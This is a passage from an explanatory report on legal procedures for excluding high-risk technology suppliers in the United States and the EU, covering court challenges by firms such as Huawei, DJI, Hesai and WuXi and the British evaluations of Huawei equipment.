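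If the council recommends action, it must notify the supplier, which has 30 days to respond. The recommendation then goes to three officials, each of whom can issue orders for a different part of the government. The homeland security secretary covers civilian agencies, the defence secretary covers the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence covers the intelligence agencies and systems that hold their most restricted information. An exclusion order stops agencies from buying a supplier's products, and a removal order requires them to take the products out of their systems. A supplier is excluded across the whole government only if all three issue exclusion orders.

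Under these orders, contractors must check a federal contracting website for new orders at least every three months and make a reasonable inquiry into their own supplies if an order might affect them. Anyone who finds a prohibited product in work for the government must report it within three business days and submit a plan for dealing with it within ten. A contractor can ask for a waiver.

Officials published the first order under the Act in September 2025, almost seven years after the Act passed. It came from the Director of National Intelligence and concerned Acronis AG, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) dates the order to 15 September, while Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025) gives 18 September. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the order's "active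 date" is 11 July, about two months before contractors could read it.

The Acronis order has no end date and covers the company's affiliates. It applies only to intelligence agencies' contracts and to systems holding restricted intelligence (Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025)), although other agencies can adopt it. According to LexBlog, the published order gives no reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether the council found a flaw in the software, a problem with the company's ownership or something else. Earlier orders may also exist that only the government and the affected contractors have seen, because agencies can write unpublished orders into individual contracts.

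### One agency's action under section 4713

FASCSA also lets the head of a single agency act without the council, under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The agency can reject a supplier that fails its supply chain requirements, declare it unfit for a contract, or tell a contractor not to use it as a subcontractor. The D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), describes these actions as barring both the agency's contracts with a supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. These actions do not stop other agencies or private customers from buying the supplier's products.

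The statute defines supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" could sabotage a covered product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, take data from it or otherwise tamper with it, at any stage from design to retirement. The person must act "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it. Covered products include almost all information technology, including cloud services. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", the term in section 3252, and this difference became important in the litigation over Anthropic.

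Normally, the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must first conclude that there is a significant supply chain risk and make a joint recommendation. The agency then notifies the supplier and gives it as much of the reasoning as national security and law enforcement permit. The supplier has 30 days to submit information and arguments against the recommendation.

After considering the supplier's reply, the agency head must decide in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The decision must also specify which purchases it covers. Section 4713 gives no examples of less intrusive measures, but they could include extra testing or keeping the product off sensitive networks. The agency must tell congressional committees which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. Because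 this notice can be classified, the supplier may never learn why the agency rejected an alternative that would have let the supplier keep selling to the government.

An agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can act before notifying the supplier. The agency must then give notice as soon as practicable, consider the supplier's response promptly and change the decision if appropriate. It must also inform Congress within seven days of acting. The statute does not define urgency, so the exception depends heavily on the agency head's judgement. The supplier has to argue against a decision already in force, which is probably harder than arguing against a proposal.

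An agency also cannot exclude an otherwise qualified supplier solely because it has foreign owners, whereas the Covered List has no such protection for foreign-made products. The agency head must review each decision every year and can delegate the power only to very senior officials. The power expires at the end of 2033.

A supplier has 60 days from notification to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court or administrative body that can hear the challenge. The same rule applies to orders that follow a council recommendation. The judges can strike down an action that is arbitrary, violates the Constitution or exceeds the agency's authority, among other grounds listed in the U.S. Code. They review the record the government compiled and do not hold a trial, so what a supplier submits in its 30 days may matter a good deal in court.

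In March 2026, the Pentagon applied both section 4713 and section 3252 to Anthropic. The government had never before used either statute against an American company, according to Quartz. There is also no public record of section 4713 being used against a foreign company before then, but agencies report its use to congressional committees and don't have to tell the public.

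## How does the European Union restrict high-risk suppliers?

The European Union (EU) recommends restrictions on high-risk suppliers, and each member state decides whether to impose them. The EU cannot yet order operators to remove a supplier's equipment. On 20 January 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Cybersecurity Act 2 (CSA2), which would change this. The member states and the European Parliament had not adopted it by early December 2026, so none of its rules are in force.

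### The 5G toolbox and its uneven use

The 5G toolbox is a set of security measures that the member states and the Commission published in January 2020, three months after their joint risk assessment. It advised governments to assess the risk of each 5G supplier and to exclude high-risk ones from the most sensitive and critical parts of the network (ADCECIJA, 2026). It also advised them to ensure that operators did not depend on a single supplier. At the same time, the EU proposed trade measures, including stricter screening of foreign investment in 5G and possible anti-dumping duties, according to Fortune (2020).

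A government that ignores the toolbox faces no penalty. The EU's founding treaty provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", and governments kept the decision about each supplier for themselves.

In June 2023 the European Commission reported that 24 of the 27 member states had adopted or were preparing laws to assess and restrict suppliers, but only ten had imposed restrictions. It also said that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers, and urged the remaining governments to act.

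Sweden was among the strictest EU countries. In October 2020 its telecoms regulator required operators to exclude Huawei and ZTE as a condition of new 5G licences and gave them until 1 January 2025 to remove the two companies' existing equipment.

In July 2024, Germany's interior ministry negotiated an agreement with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. The operators have until the end of 2029 to replace the two companies' software in the critical systems that manage their access and transport networks. They can keep Huawei's antennas and radio units. This costs them less than full removal, but they will continue to need Huawei for spare parts and repairs.

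Spain passed a law in 2022 that lets the government classify suppliers as high-risk. The Spanish press reported in 2025 that the interior ministry had nevertheless bought Huawei storage equipment for court-ordered wiretaps. Telefónica has to remove Huawei from its core network in Germany by a fixed date but has no such deadline in Spain.

### Risk assessments and key assets under CSA2

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out a framework for all critical sectors. It covers 18 sectors, including banking, health, drinking water, food, space and public administration, according to Hogan Lovells. The Commission chose this broader framework over publishing more voluntary toolboxes or turning the 5G toolbox into law. The law firm COBALT calls the choice a significant departure from the voluntary approach.

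The framework addresses non-technical risk, because other EU laws already cover flaws in products. In most sectors the process would begin with a risk assessment. The Commission, or at least three member states, could request one from the NIS Cooperation Group, a forum of national cybersecurity authorities. EU law already allows the group to make such assessments. CSA2 would set a six-month deadline and attach legal consequences to the result. The group would identify the main attackers and weaknesses and propose a list of "key ICT assets", the information and communications technology that most needs protection. If the Commission had reason to believe that a significant threat required action, it could consult the member states and carry out the assessment itself.

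The Commission would then decide which assets are key. It would consider whether the assets perform essential and sensitive functions, whether an incident could cause serious disruption or leak data, and whether operators depend on only a few suppliers for those assets. Vendor concentration could therefore help bring a product under the rules. The Commission cites airport-style security scanners as an example of a product at risk, because an attacker who controlled one could let prohibited items through a checkpoint.

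The Commission would need to consult a committee of member-state officials for most of these decisions. A qualified majority of states could block a draft decision, but a single government could not.

### Designating countries and companies

Under the January text, the Commission could designate a country that poses "serious and structural" non-technical risks. One criterion is whether the country's laws or practices require companies to report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them, which could give the state's hackers a head start. China has had such a rule since 2021. The Commission would also consider whether courts and democratic bodies can correct abuses, whether attackers controlled from the country have targeted others, and whether its government helps stop them. Agence Europe's *Revision of Cybersecurity Act already drawing criticism from China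 and Huawei* points out that the proposal names no country or company.

Every company based in a designated country, or controlled from it, would count as a high-risk supplier. Control means having decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies, and the Commission would also infer it if the company's executive management were located in the country. If the Commission designated China, Volvo Cars would be a high-risk supplier because of its Chinese owners. A ban would affect Volvo only where operators in the 18 sectors used its technology in key assets.

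The Commission would publish lists of high-risk suppliers after examining their ownership. It could assume foreign control if a supplier failed to answer its questions in time. Suppliers could comment on the preliminary findings, but only on where they are based and who owns or controls them, so evidence of good engineering would not help at this stage.

The proposal also contains a way to ban one company without designating its country:

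| | Supplier from a designated country | Individually banned company |
|---|---|---|
| Required finding | The country poses serious and structural risks, and the supplier is based there or controlled from there | In exceptional circumstances, the company's components pose a significant non-technical risk to activities in at least three member states |
| Reach of the ban | Key ICT assets | Any use by the types of operator that the Commission specifies |
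| Supplier's hearing | On its location, ownership and control | Before the ban, with a faster procedure if urgent |
| Exemption | On application, with a decision within nine months | No procedure |
| Maximum fine for an operator | 7% of worldwide annual turnover | No specific maximum |

Companies in both columns would also lose the right to help write European cybersecurity standards, hold European cybersecurity certificates, bid for public contracts to supply key assets, and take part in related EU-funded projects.

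### Measures, exemptions and fines

A ban is the most severe measure in the proposal. The Commission could instead require operators to disclose their suppliers, stop sending data to certain countries, separate parts of their networks, disable remote access or use maintenance staff vetted by the authorities. It could also order them to diversify their suppliers. These milder measures do not require a high-risk label, so the Commission could order an operator to depend less on a supplier that is not considered high-risk. Before imposing any of them, it would have to assess the economic effects and whether other suppliers are available, and it would have to review its decisions at least every three years.

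A supplier from a designated country could ask for an exemption from the bans on use and public procurement. It would have to present "clear evidence" that its safeguards rule out undue interference by that country's government. The Commission could set a time limit on the exemption and require regular outside audits. It would charge a fee for each application and publish the names of exempted companies.

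Huawei would probably find this test very hard to meet because it cannot change Chinese intelligence law. A company might have a better chance if it handed its updates and maintenance to an independent European firm, but the Commission could still refuse an exemption if it thought one would harm the EU's interests.

Telecoms operators would face the strictest rules. The proposal lists their key assets in an annex, so the Commission would not need a new risk assessment before requiring removal. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months to complete the removal after the Commission published the relevant list of suppliers. The Commission would set the periods for fixed and satellite networks later.

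The 36-month limit is short compared with national deadlines. Britain gave its operators more than seven years to remove Huawei from 5G, and German operators have more than five years to replace their management systems. If the final annex covers radio hardware and the Commission lists Huawei, German operators would also have to remove equipment that their government has allowed them to keep.

Under the proposal, national authorities would enforce the rules. They could inspect premises and demand a machine-readable list of the hardware and software in a network. They would be forbidden to take instructions from any other public body, whereas in Britain a minister decides who has broken the rules.

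Operators would face fines of up to 1% of their group's worldwide annual turnover for failing to disclose their suppliers, 2% for ignoring the other milder measures, and 7% for using banned components in key assets. The British maximum is 10% of turnover from the relevant business only, so a large multinational could pay more under the EU rules.

### The negotiations up to December 2026

Within a day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the plan lacked a factual basis and politicised cybersecurity, and warned that Beijing would take "necessary measures" to protect its companies, according to MLex's *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers* (2026). Huawei argued that judging suppliers by country of origin instead of technical evidence would violate the EU's principles of fairness and proportionality and its trade obligations. The proposal already requires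 measures to be proportionate and consistent with the EU's international commitments.

In April, the European Economic and Social Committee, or EESC (2026), voted 193 to none to adopt a non-binding opinion welcoming the revision. The committee advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups.

EU member states have proposed making the 36-month deadline more flexible, depending on the security risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to a document seen by Reuters and cited in Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. Flexibility would help an operator that cannot find a replacement in time. But it could also bring back the differences between countries that CSA2 is supposed to reduce, particularly if each government could set its own date.

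In September the chief executives of 17 European telecoms operators issued a joint statement against the removal rules. They warned of costs of up to €40 billion, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). They also said that removal could use up money needed for 5G and 6G and disrupt services, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The operators would have to carry out the removal, so they have useful knowledge of the difficulties and a financial reason to emphasise them.

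The largest change came in late November, when the member states reportedly agreed to drop the plan to designate countries. They feared Chinese trade retaliation, according to Politico's reporting, summarised in Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Regulators would still be able to restrict individual companies and order the removal of dangerous equipment, so Huawei remains exposed. The EU would consider risks from foreign countries when assessing each sector, without singling out a country, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026).

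The governments cannot settle this alone, because the European Parliament has an equal say. At least one of its members, Bart Groothuis of the Netherlands, has criticised the change, arguing that failing to name high-risk adversaries could weaken the EU's geopolitical influence. This is his own view, not the Parliament's, but the Parliament's negotiators could still try to restore country designation.

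### Naming countries or naming companies

Several governments had reportedly worried that designating whole countries would shift the assessment from technical risk towards geopolitics. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company would be labelled high-risk because of its location or ownership, without anyone examining the company itself. If China were designated, the label could extend to Volvo Cars, a Swedish company majority-owned by China's Geely. An individual decision requires the Commission to explain why a particular company is dangerous, which gives that company specific reasons to dispute.

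Designating a country has practical advantages, however, if the risk comes from a state's power to compel its companies. That risk applies to all of them, and a list of names, like the FCC's early entries, will always miss some. CSA2 would partly solve this problem by extending a ban on one company to every company it controls, but an independent Chinese competitor could still take the banned company's place.

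Dropping the designation of countries may also do less to calm Beijing than the governments hope. Kitson reports that the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU called the change a positive development. But China's foreign ministry objected in January to the planned phase-out as a whole, and removing Huawei would hurt China's largest telecoms supplier whether or not the EU named China.

In the January text, the telecoms phase-out relies on a list of high-risk suppliers that the Commission would draw up mainly from designated countries, and only suppliers from those countries can apply for an exemption. If lawmakers remove country designation and rely on the individual ban as it stands, each supplier would be assessed individually but could no longer apply for an exemption, and the ban could extend beyond key assets. Lawmakers would need to add an exemption procedure and a maximum fine to make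 individual bans as predictable as the system they replace.

### National security and the EU's power to act

The Commission bases CSA2 on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that improve the working of the single market. The EU adopted its current Cybersecurity Act on the same basis in 2019. The Commission argues that some governments have already designated high-risk suppliers and others probably will. It says that differing national rules would complicate business across borders and leave some countries more vulnerable, which would also affect their neighbours. Telefónica is an example of the cross-border problem, because it has different obligations in Germany and Spain.

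Opponents of this view start from the treaty, which reserves national security to the member states. Officials often need secret intelligence to decide whether a foreign state might use a supplier for espionage or sabotage. National governments collect that intelligence, and the Commission depends on what they choose to share. National governments also bear the consequences if a trading partner retaliates.

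The Commission answers that CSA2 would not prevent further national action on security. Member states could keep or adopt stricter rules that comply with EU law, but this helps only governments that want more protection. A government that had studied Huawei and decided to accept the risk would lose that choice, even though deciding how much risk to accept is a large part of national security policy. Stricter national rules would also preserve some of the differences on which the Commission bases its single-market argument. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it, since many EU laws set only a minimum standard.

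The EU can probably take some action on matters of national security, because its Court of Justice has held that governments cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The Commission's case is strongest for rules on certification, public procurement and EU funding, and for common deadlines that affect operators in several countries. It was weakest for designating countries. The EU normally adopts sanctions against a foreign state through its foreign policy, where each government has a veto, but under CSA2 the Commission could have designated a country over the objections of a minority of governments. By dropping this power, the member states would remove the part of the proposal most open to legal challenge. A ban on an individual company would still rest on a judgement about foreign influence, so a government that disagreed could raise the same objection.

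## Can a designated supplier win in court?

Suppliers sometimes win, but their wins seldom end the restriction permanently. Judges rarely dispute a government's view that a supplier is dangerous, but they have ruled against officials who misread their evidence, hid their reasons, gave the supplier no chance to reply or applied a law more broadly than its text allowed. Officials can often correct these faults and designate the supplier again. Most of the decided cases are American. Operators who must replace equipment can also claim compensation, and a Danish operator won some in June 2026.

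### Punishment without trial

The US Constitution forbids Congress from passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person or company without a trial. Kaspersky argued that the act of Congress that removed its products from federal systems was a bill of attainder, and Huawei argued the same about section 889, but both companies lost.

The D.C. Circuit rejected Kaspersky's claim in November 2018. The judges compared the ban with historical punishments, asked whether it served a purpose other than punishment, and looked for signs that Congress had meant to punish. They concluded that Congress had acted to protect federal computers from a company that the Russian government might exploit. Kaspersky had also challenged the earlier Homeland Security directive, but the court dismissed that claim because overturning the directive would not have helped the company while the act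 remained in force.

A federal judge in Texas dismissed Huawei's suit against Section 889 in February 2020 on similar grounds. The provision goes further than the Kaspersky ban because it also covers contractors' own equipment, but the judge saw it as a limit on federal spending that left Huawei free to sell to other American customers. He also rejected Huawei's claims that Congress had denied it due process and taken over the work of the courts and the executive.

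Both rulings relied partly on the company's ability to keep serving other customers. A statute that closed the whole American market to one named company would probably be easier to challenge as punishment. The 2024 ban on Kaspersky's sales to private customers did not raise this question, because the Commerce Department imposed it and the constitutional rule applies only to legislatures.

### Lack of authority

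Huawei also challenged a 2019 FCC rule that barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on equipment from companies the FCC considered a security threat. It argued that the FCC, as a communications regulator, had no authority to judge foreign threats. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule in June 2021. Congress had told the FCC to manage the subsidies in the public interest, and the judges thought this included network security. They declined to review the FCC's initial designation of Huawei because it was not yet final when the company sued.

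DJI is now making a similar argument about the Covered List. Its *Petition for Review* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court for the western states, argues that the FCC exceeded its authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Constitution. In March, the FCC (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the commissioners had not yet reviewed the entry. DJI, which had already asked the agency to reconsider, opposed the motion in April (*Petitioners' Opposition to Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). If the court agrees with the FCC, DJI will have to wait for the commissioners' review while the restriction stays in force.

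### Lack of evidence

Suppliers have had more success when they disputed the facts behind their own listing. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks substantial evidence. To meet the substantial evidence test, the government needs only enough relevant evidence for a reasonable person to accept its conclusion.

In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, on a list of companies with Chinese military ties, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon's case relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence and on a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. In March a federal judge in Washington blocked the listing. He noted that these technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics and found too little evidence of a military connection. The Pentagon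 agreed in May to remove Xiaomi. That month the same judge blocked the listing of Luokung, a Chinese mapping company, for similar reasons. Both rulings were preliminary injunctions, which temporarily protect a company that will probably win its case and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm before the case ends.

The current list comes from section 1260H of a 2021 defence law, which requires the Pentagon to name "Chinese military companies" every year. The Pentagon may not contract with these companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their goods or services through its contractors either, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). In June 2026 the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers. In a single sentence of explanation, it alleged that WuXi AppTec had indirect ties to the state body that owns many Chinese companies,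 a defence-industry regulator and the army.

Chief Judge James Boasberg found all three claims faulty. Officials had written that AVIC, a state-owned group, held 5.32% of WuXi. In fact, an AVIC fund had invested 5.32% of its portfolio in WuXi, a stake worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company. The alleged tie to the regulator came from approvals for clinical studies that mentioned WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The tie to the army was a single study at a military hospital, where the applicant was a European drug company and a WuXi subsidiary served as a laboratory. On 7 August the judge barred the Pentagon from enforcing the listing during the case, partly because customers had ended, paused or redirected projects within weeks.

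DJI could not show errors of that kind. A planning agency with military links had recognised the drone maker as a national technology centre, and the Pentagon took this as evidence that it was receiving Chinese government assistance. DJI replied that the status made it eligible for subsidies but did not show that it received any. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote for the D.C. Circuit on 14 August that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI was paid from a news article saying that such centres enjoy cash subsidies and tax benefits. DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI said had the same status. The court answered that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one.

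### Overbreadth

In April 2024 the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua partly won a case against the FCC in the D.C. Circuit. The FCC had refused to authorise their new cameras for certain security uses, including the surveillance of critical infrastructure. The companies argued that their cameras did not belong on the Covered List. The judges rejected that argument because the cameras were already on the list when Congress passed a law in 2021 that relied on it.

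Hikvision and Dahua won on the meaning of "critical infrastructure". The FCC had extended the term to any system or asset connected to 16 broad sectors, including food, agriculture and commercial buildings, so the ban could have covered a camera in an ordinary shop. The court struck down this definition and told the FCC to write and justify a narrower one. The ruling limited where the ban applied, but both companies stayed on the list, and the court did not question the security judgement behind the ban.

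### Notice and a chance to reply

DJI also argued that the Pentagon should have warned the company before listing it. DJI lost, but four days later the same court accepted a different version of the argument made by Hesai, a Chinese maker of lidar sensors, which use light to measure distance and help cars drive themselves.

The Constitution guarantees due process only to someone who loses a protected interest, and damage to reputation alone does not count. A company must also show that the government took away a legal right, such as the right to compete for public contracts, or that the label largely shut it out of its trade. DJI argued that the label had largely shut it out of its trade, but this argument was weak because, according to testimony the judges cited, DJI held 90% of the global consumer drone market. Hesai instead cited the laws that bar listed companies from federal contracts,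 and the court found this sufficient. The same laws apply to DJI, but its lawyers had not developed the point on appeal.

In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for the court that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a listing final. The Pentagon had objected that a warning would let companies hide their ties to foreign governments by moving assets or concealing their owners. The court wanted a specific reason to expect this from Hesai, a publicly traded company that was already on the list. It also refused to assume that Hesai's response would have made no difference.

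The reasoning could extend to section 3252 and the Covered List, neither of which guarantees that a supplier will receive notice. A supplier excluded from government business under either one could now cite Hesai's case, although the government could still argue that an emergency justified acting before giving notice.

### Secret evidence and deference

The Pentagon gave DJI a report explaining its January 2025 listing, but blacked out every word on how the company contributes to China's defence industry. In September 2025, the trial judge still upheld the finding that DJI contributes to that industry, relying on other parts of the report and arguments from the government's lawyers. The D.C. Circuit reversed this part of the ruling because a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave. The trial judge can now read the classified version and decide whether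 DJI or its lawyers may see any of it.

A 2024 amendment allows the government to show classified evidence about these listings to the judge alone. DJI could therefore lose because of evidence it cannot see or correct. This is a serious weakness, given the mistakes WuXi exposed in unclassified material. Hesai's right to reply does not solve the problem, since it covers only unclassified evidence.

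British courts can hold closed hearings in which a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party. The advocate generally cannot discuss that evidence with the party. No supplier is publicly known to have challenged the 2022 Huawei direction in such a hearing. A challenge would be difficult because the Act leaves the decision largely to the minister's judgement. A court would probably examine whether that judgement was lawful and rational rather than substitute its own view of the danger.

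Swedish judges also accepted a prediction of harm. Huawei challenged the 5G licence conditions of October 2020. A court suspended them that November, but a higher court reversed the suspension in December. Huawei lost again in June 2021, as The Star's *Huawei 5G ban is upheld by Swedish court* (2021) reported. A year later the administrative court of appeal in Stockholm rejected Huawei's appeal because it thought it fair to assume that Huawei products in central 5G functions "can cause harm to Sweden's security", according to AFP's *Huawei loses Swedish appeal over 5G ban* (2022).

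### What a supplier gains by winning

The WuXi injunction allows the Pentagon to list the company again if it describes the evidence accurately and explains why it meets the legal test. The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list in November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026). The company may still face restrictions under another law. The White House budget office is due to publish a list of biotechnology "companies of concern" by 18 December, and Ropes & Gray say that list could include WuXi on separate grounds.

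The court gave Hesai a right to be heard but left the company's 2024 designation in force while the Pentagon corrects the procedure. The Pentagon had already listed Hesai again in June 2026. The June list also includes DJI, with several new reasons. Because the Pentagon publishes a new list every year, it can change its case against a company that is still challenging an earlier listing.

An early order therefore matters a great deal to a supplier. Xiaomi and WuXi each won an order within about two months of being listed, before they had lost most of the business at risk. Hesai waited more than two years after its first listing for its ruling.

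A supplier can also challenge the side effects of a listing. In October 2026 a judge ruled that the government could not deny Pentagon contracts to companies merely because they used firms that also lobbied for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, according to *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). The ruling did not remove Alibaba from the list. Alibaba had reportedly dropped dozens of lobbyists after its listing in June. Anthropic, the American AI company, won a broader ruling in August, when a judge found that the Pentagon had blacklisted it in unlawful retaliation (Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026)).

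### Proportionality and payment to operators

An operator can argue that the state should pay to replace a supplier's equipment without disputing that the supplier is dangerous. The Estonian operator Elisa also contested the restriction itself. In 2022 it applied for permission to use Huawei hardware and software in its 2G to 5G networks, and the authorities refused because they considered Huawei high-risk. Elisa filed a complaint on 1 December 2022, according to COBALT's *Considerations for the restriction of technology on national security*. The administrative court in Tallinn then asked the EU's Court of Justice how EU law applied.

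Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice, concluded on 19 March 2026 that EU telecoms law covers the Estonian rules even though they serve national security, according to Covington's *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026). Her opinion does not bind the judges, and the Court does not appear to have given judgment by early December.

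The *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) concludes that states may exclude equipment because of who makes it, but that courts must be able to review whether the decision is proportionate. Under the opinion, authorities must assess how the operator would use the equipment and what risks this creates, rather than rely on a general suspicion, although they may draw on risk assessments by EU bodies and other governments. It would also let them judge a manufacturer from outside the EU differently from a European one. If the judges agree, a government would find it harder to defend a ban that treats an antenna in the same way as a core router without explaining why.

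The opinion is less helpful to operators seeking compensation. Ćapeta regards a ban on using equipment as a limit on the use of property, not a deprivation of it, so an operator is not normally entitled to compensation unless a national court finds the burden disproportionately heavy.

Denmark's Eastern High Court was more generous to an operator on 24 June 2026, awarding TDC NET 80 million kroner (about $12 million) plus interest. In 2023, Denmark's Centre for Cybersecurity had ordered TDC NET, the country's largest digital-infrastructure operator, to remove Huawei from a high-capacity fibre network. The court held that the order was lawful but amounted to expropriation.

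TDC NET had built the network in good faith since 2011, and the ban in practice required it to replace all of it. The court also stressed that the order targeted TDC NET alone and "went beyond ordinary regulation", according to Xu's *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m* (2026). According to B.T.'s *Staten skal betale 80 millioner til TDC for at fjerne Huawei-udstyr* (2026), the state's lawyers had argued that the company extended its Huawei contract when it already knew that Huawei had spied on it. TDC NET had asked for 195 million kroner, but the court considered its estimate of the loss too uncertain.

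The 2021 Danish act provides for full compensation when a ban amounts to expropriation, according to the official legal database Retsinformation. Operators elsewhere may have no such guarantee. The Danish court's reasoning would also help them less if their government imposed the same rule on the whole industry, because the court gave weight to the order's singling out of one company.

The Danish state has appealed the expropriation question to the Supreme Court (B.T.'s *Staten fortsætter opgør mod TDC i Højesteret* (2026)). In February the Danish ministry responsible for public safety said that the Estonian case could affect Denmark's telecoms security law, according to MLex's *Denmark flags EU law fears over Estonian Huawei security dispute* (2026).

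In January 2022, Huawei brought a claim for compensation against Sweden at the World Bank's arbitration centre under an investment treaty between China and Sweden. Such treaties protect foreign investors from unfair treatment and from expropriation without payment. The claim was still pending in early 2025. Arbitrators could order Sweden to pay damages even though Swedish courts have upheld the ban, but this would not oblige Swedish operators to buy from Huawei again.

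## Does removing a supplier make a network safer?

Removing a supplier makes a network safer if the supplier's equipment gives attackers an opportunity they would otherwise lack and the replacement does not create an equal risk. British inspectors have shown that Huawei's engineering was poor, but there is much less public evidence that anyone has used Huawei equipment against a customer. Chinese hackers have also broken into American phone companies through American equipment. The case for removal therefore depends mainly on what a supplier could do in a future crisis.

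### What British inspectors found

Since 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, has examined the products Huawei sells to British operators. Huawei owns and pays for the centre, but the NCSC directs it, and its roughly 40 staff need the same security clearance as intelligence officers. A board of officials, operators and a Huawei executive publishes a yearly report.

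According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre evaluated 42 products in 2019 and found "serious and systematic defects". Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and memory errors in parts of a product that anyone could reach. Critical flaws in broadband equipment forced operators to take emergency measures, and Huawei's fix introduced another major flaw. Many circuit boards also ran an outdated operating system from another company.

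An attacker who knew of these flaws and could reach the equipment might have read users' traffic or shut down part of a network. The NCSC knew of no case of anyone exploiting them in Britain and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. The flaws were dangerous because any capable hacker could use them, working for any country.

A year later Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre had reported, and only a quarter of the outdated boards still needed work. But the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering, because inspectors kept finding new problems. According to Capacity's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*, the company emphasised the Oversight Board's praise for its repairs and said it was the only vendor to operate under such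 a centre.

Huawei's reply points to a gap in the evidence. The reports show that its products fell short of the NCSC's standard, but not that Ericsson's or Nokia's were better. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, a commentary from a British defence institute, argues that no vendor is truly "trusted". An operator that replaces badly written software with software nobody has examined as closely may be safer, but the inspections cannot show that it is.

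### Sanctions and the limits of inspection

Until May 2020 the NCSC thought it could manage the risk from Huawei's access equipment. Huawei had prepared for the first American sanctions, in 2019, by stockpiling parts and designing its own chips to replace American ones. Stricter American rules in 2020 also covered chips that Huawei designed but other companies made with American tools.

The NCSC considered how Huawei might continue to supply Britain legally if the sanctions stayed in place. Huawei could redesign its products around generic processors, which is risky because engineers normally choose the processor at the start. It could also develop chips and manufacturing tools without American technology, a "truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades. The agency expected hurried work with untested tools to worsen Huawei's existing quality problems, so it doubted that inspectors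 could ever vouch for the resulting products.

The sanctions also threatened the inspections directly. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so Huawei could not legally send it the affected products or their designs. Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a separate company in November 2020.

The NCSC predicted that it would be unable to check the new products, but it had not shown by testing that they were worse. Even so, a government that already distrusts a supplier has good reason to stop buying products it cannot inspect. The argument is weaker for older equipment, whose defects the inspectors understood fairly well.

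The NCSC considered removing all Huawei equipment from Britain's fixed and mobile networks and concluded that the risks of removal "far outweighed" those of keeping it. Replacing so much equipment quickly could cause failures. It would also leave operators almost no capacity to improve their defences against other cyber threats, which the agency considered the most significant danger to British networks. The British order's long deadlines and narrower scope avoid part of this problem.

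### Chinese law and alleged misuse

IT World Canada noted that the inspectors did not consider whether China could force Huawei to help its intelligence agencies. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law.

Huawei denies that the state could force it to harm its customers. In 2018 it gave the FCC an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law does not let the authorities order a manufacturer to plant hidden access in its equipment. The American legal scholar Donald Clarke replied that the wording of the law matters less than whether a company could resist the state in practice. Clarke's point seems stronger, because a legal limit protects foreign customers only if a Chinese court would enforce it against the security services. His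 argument shows that the state could probably compel Huawei, but it is not evidence that the state has done so.

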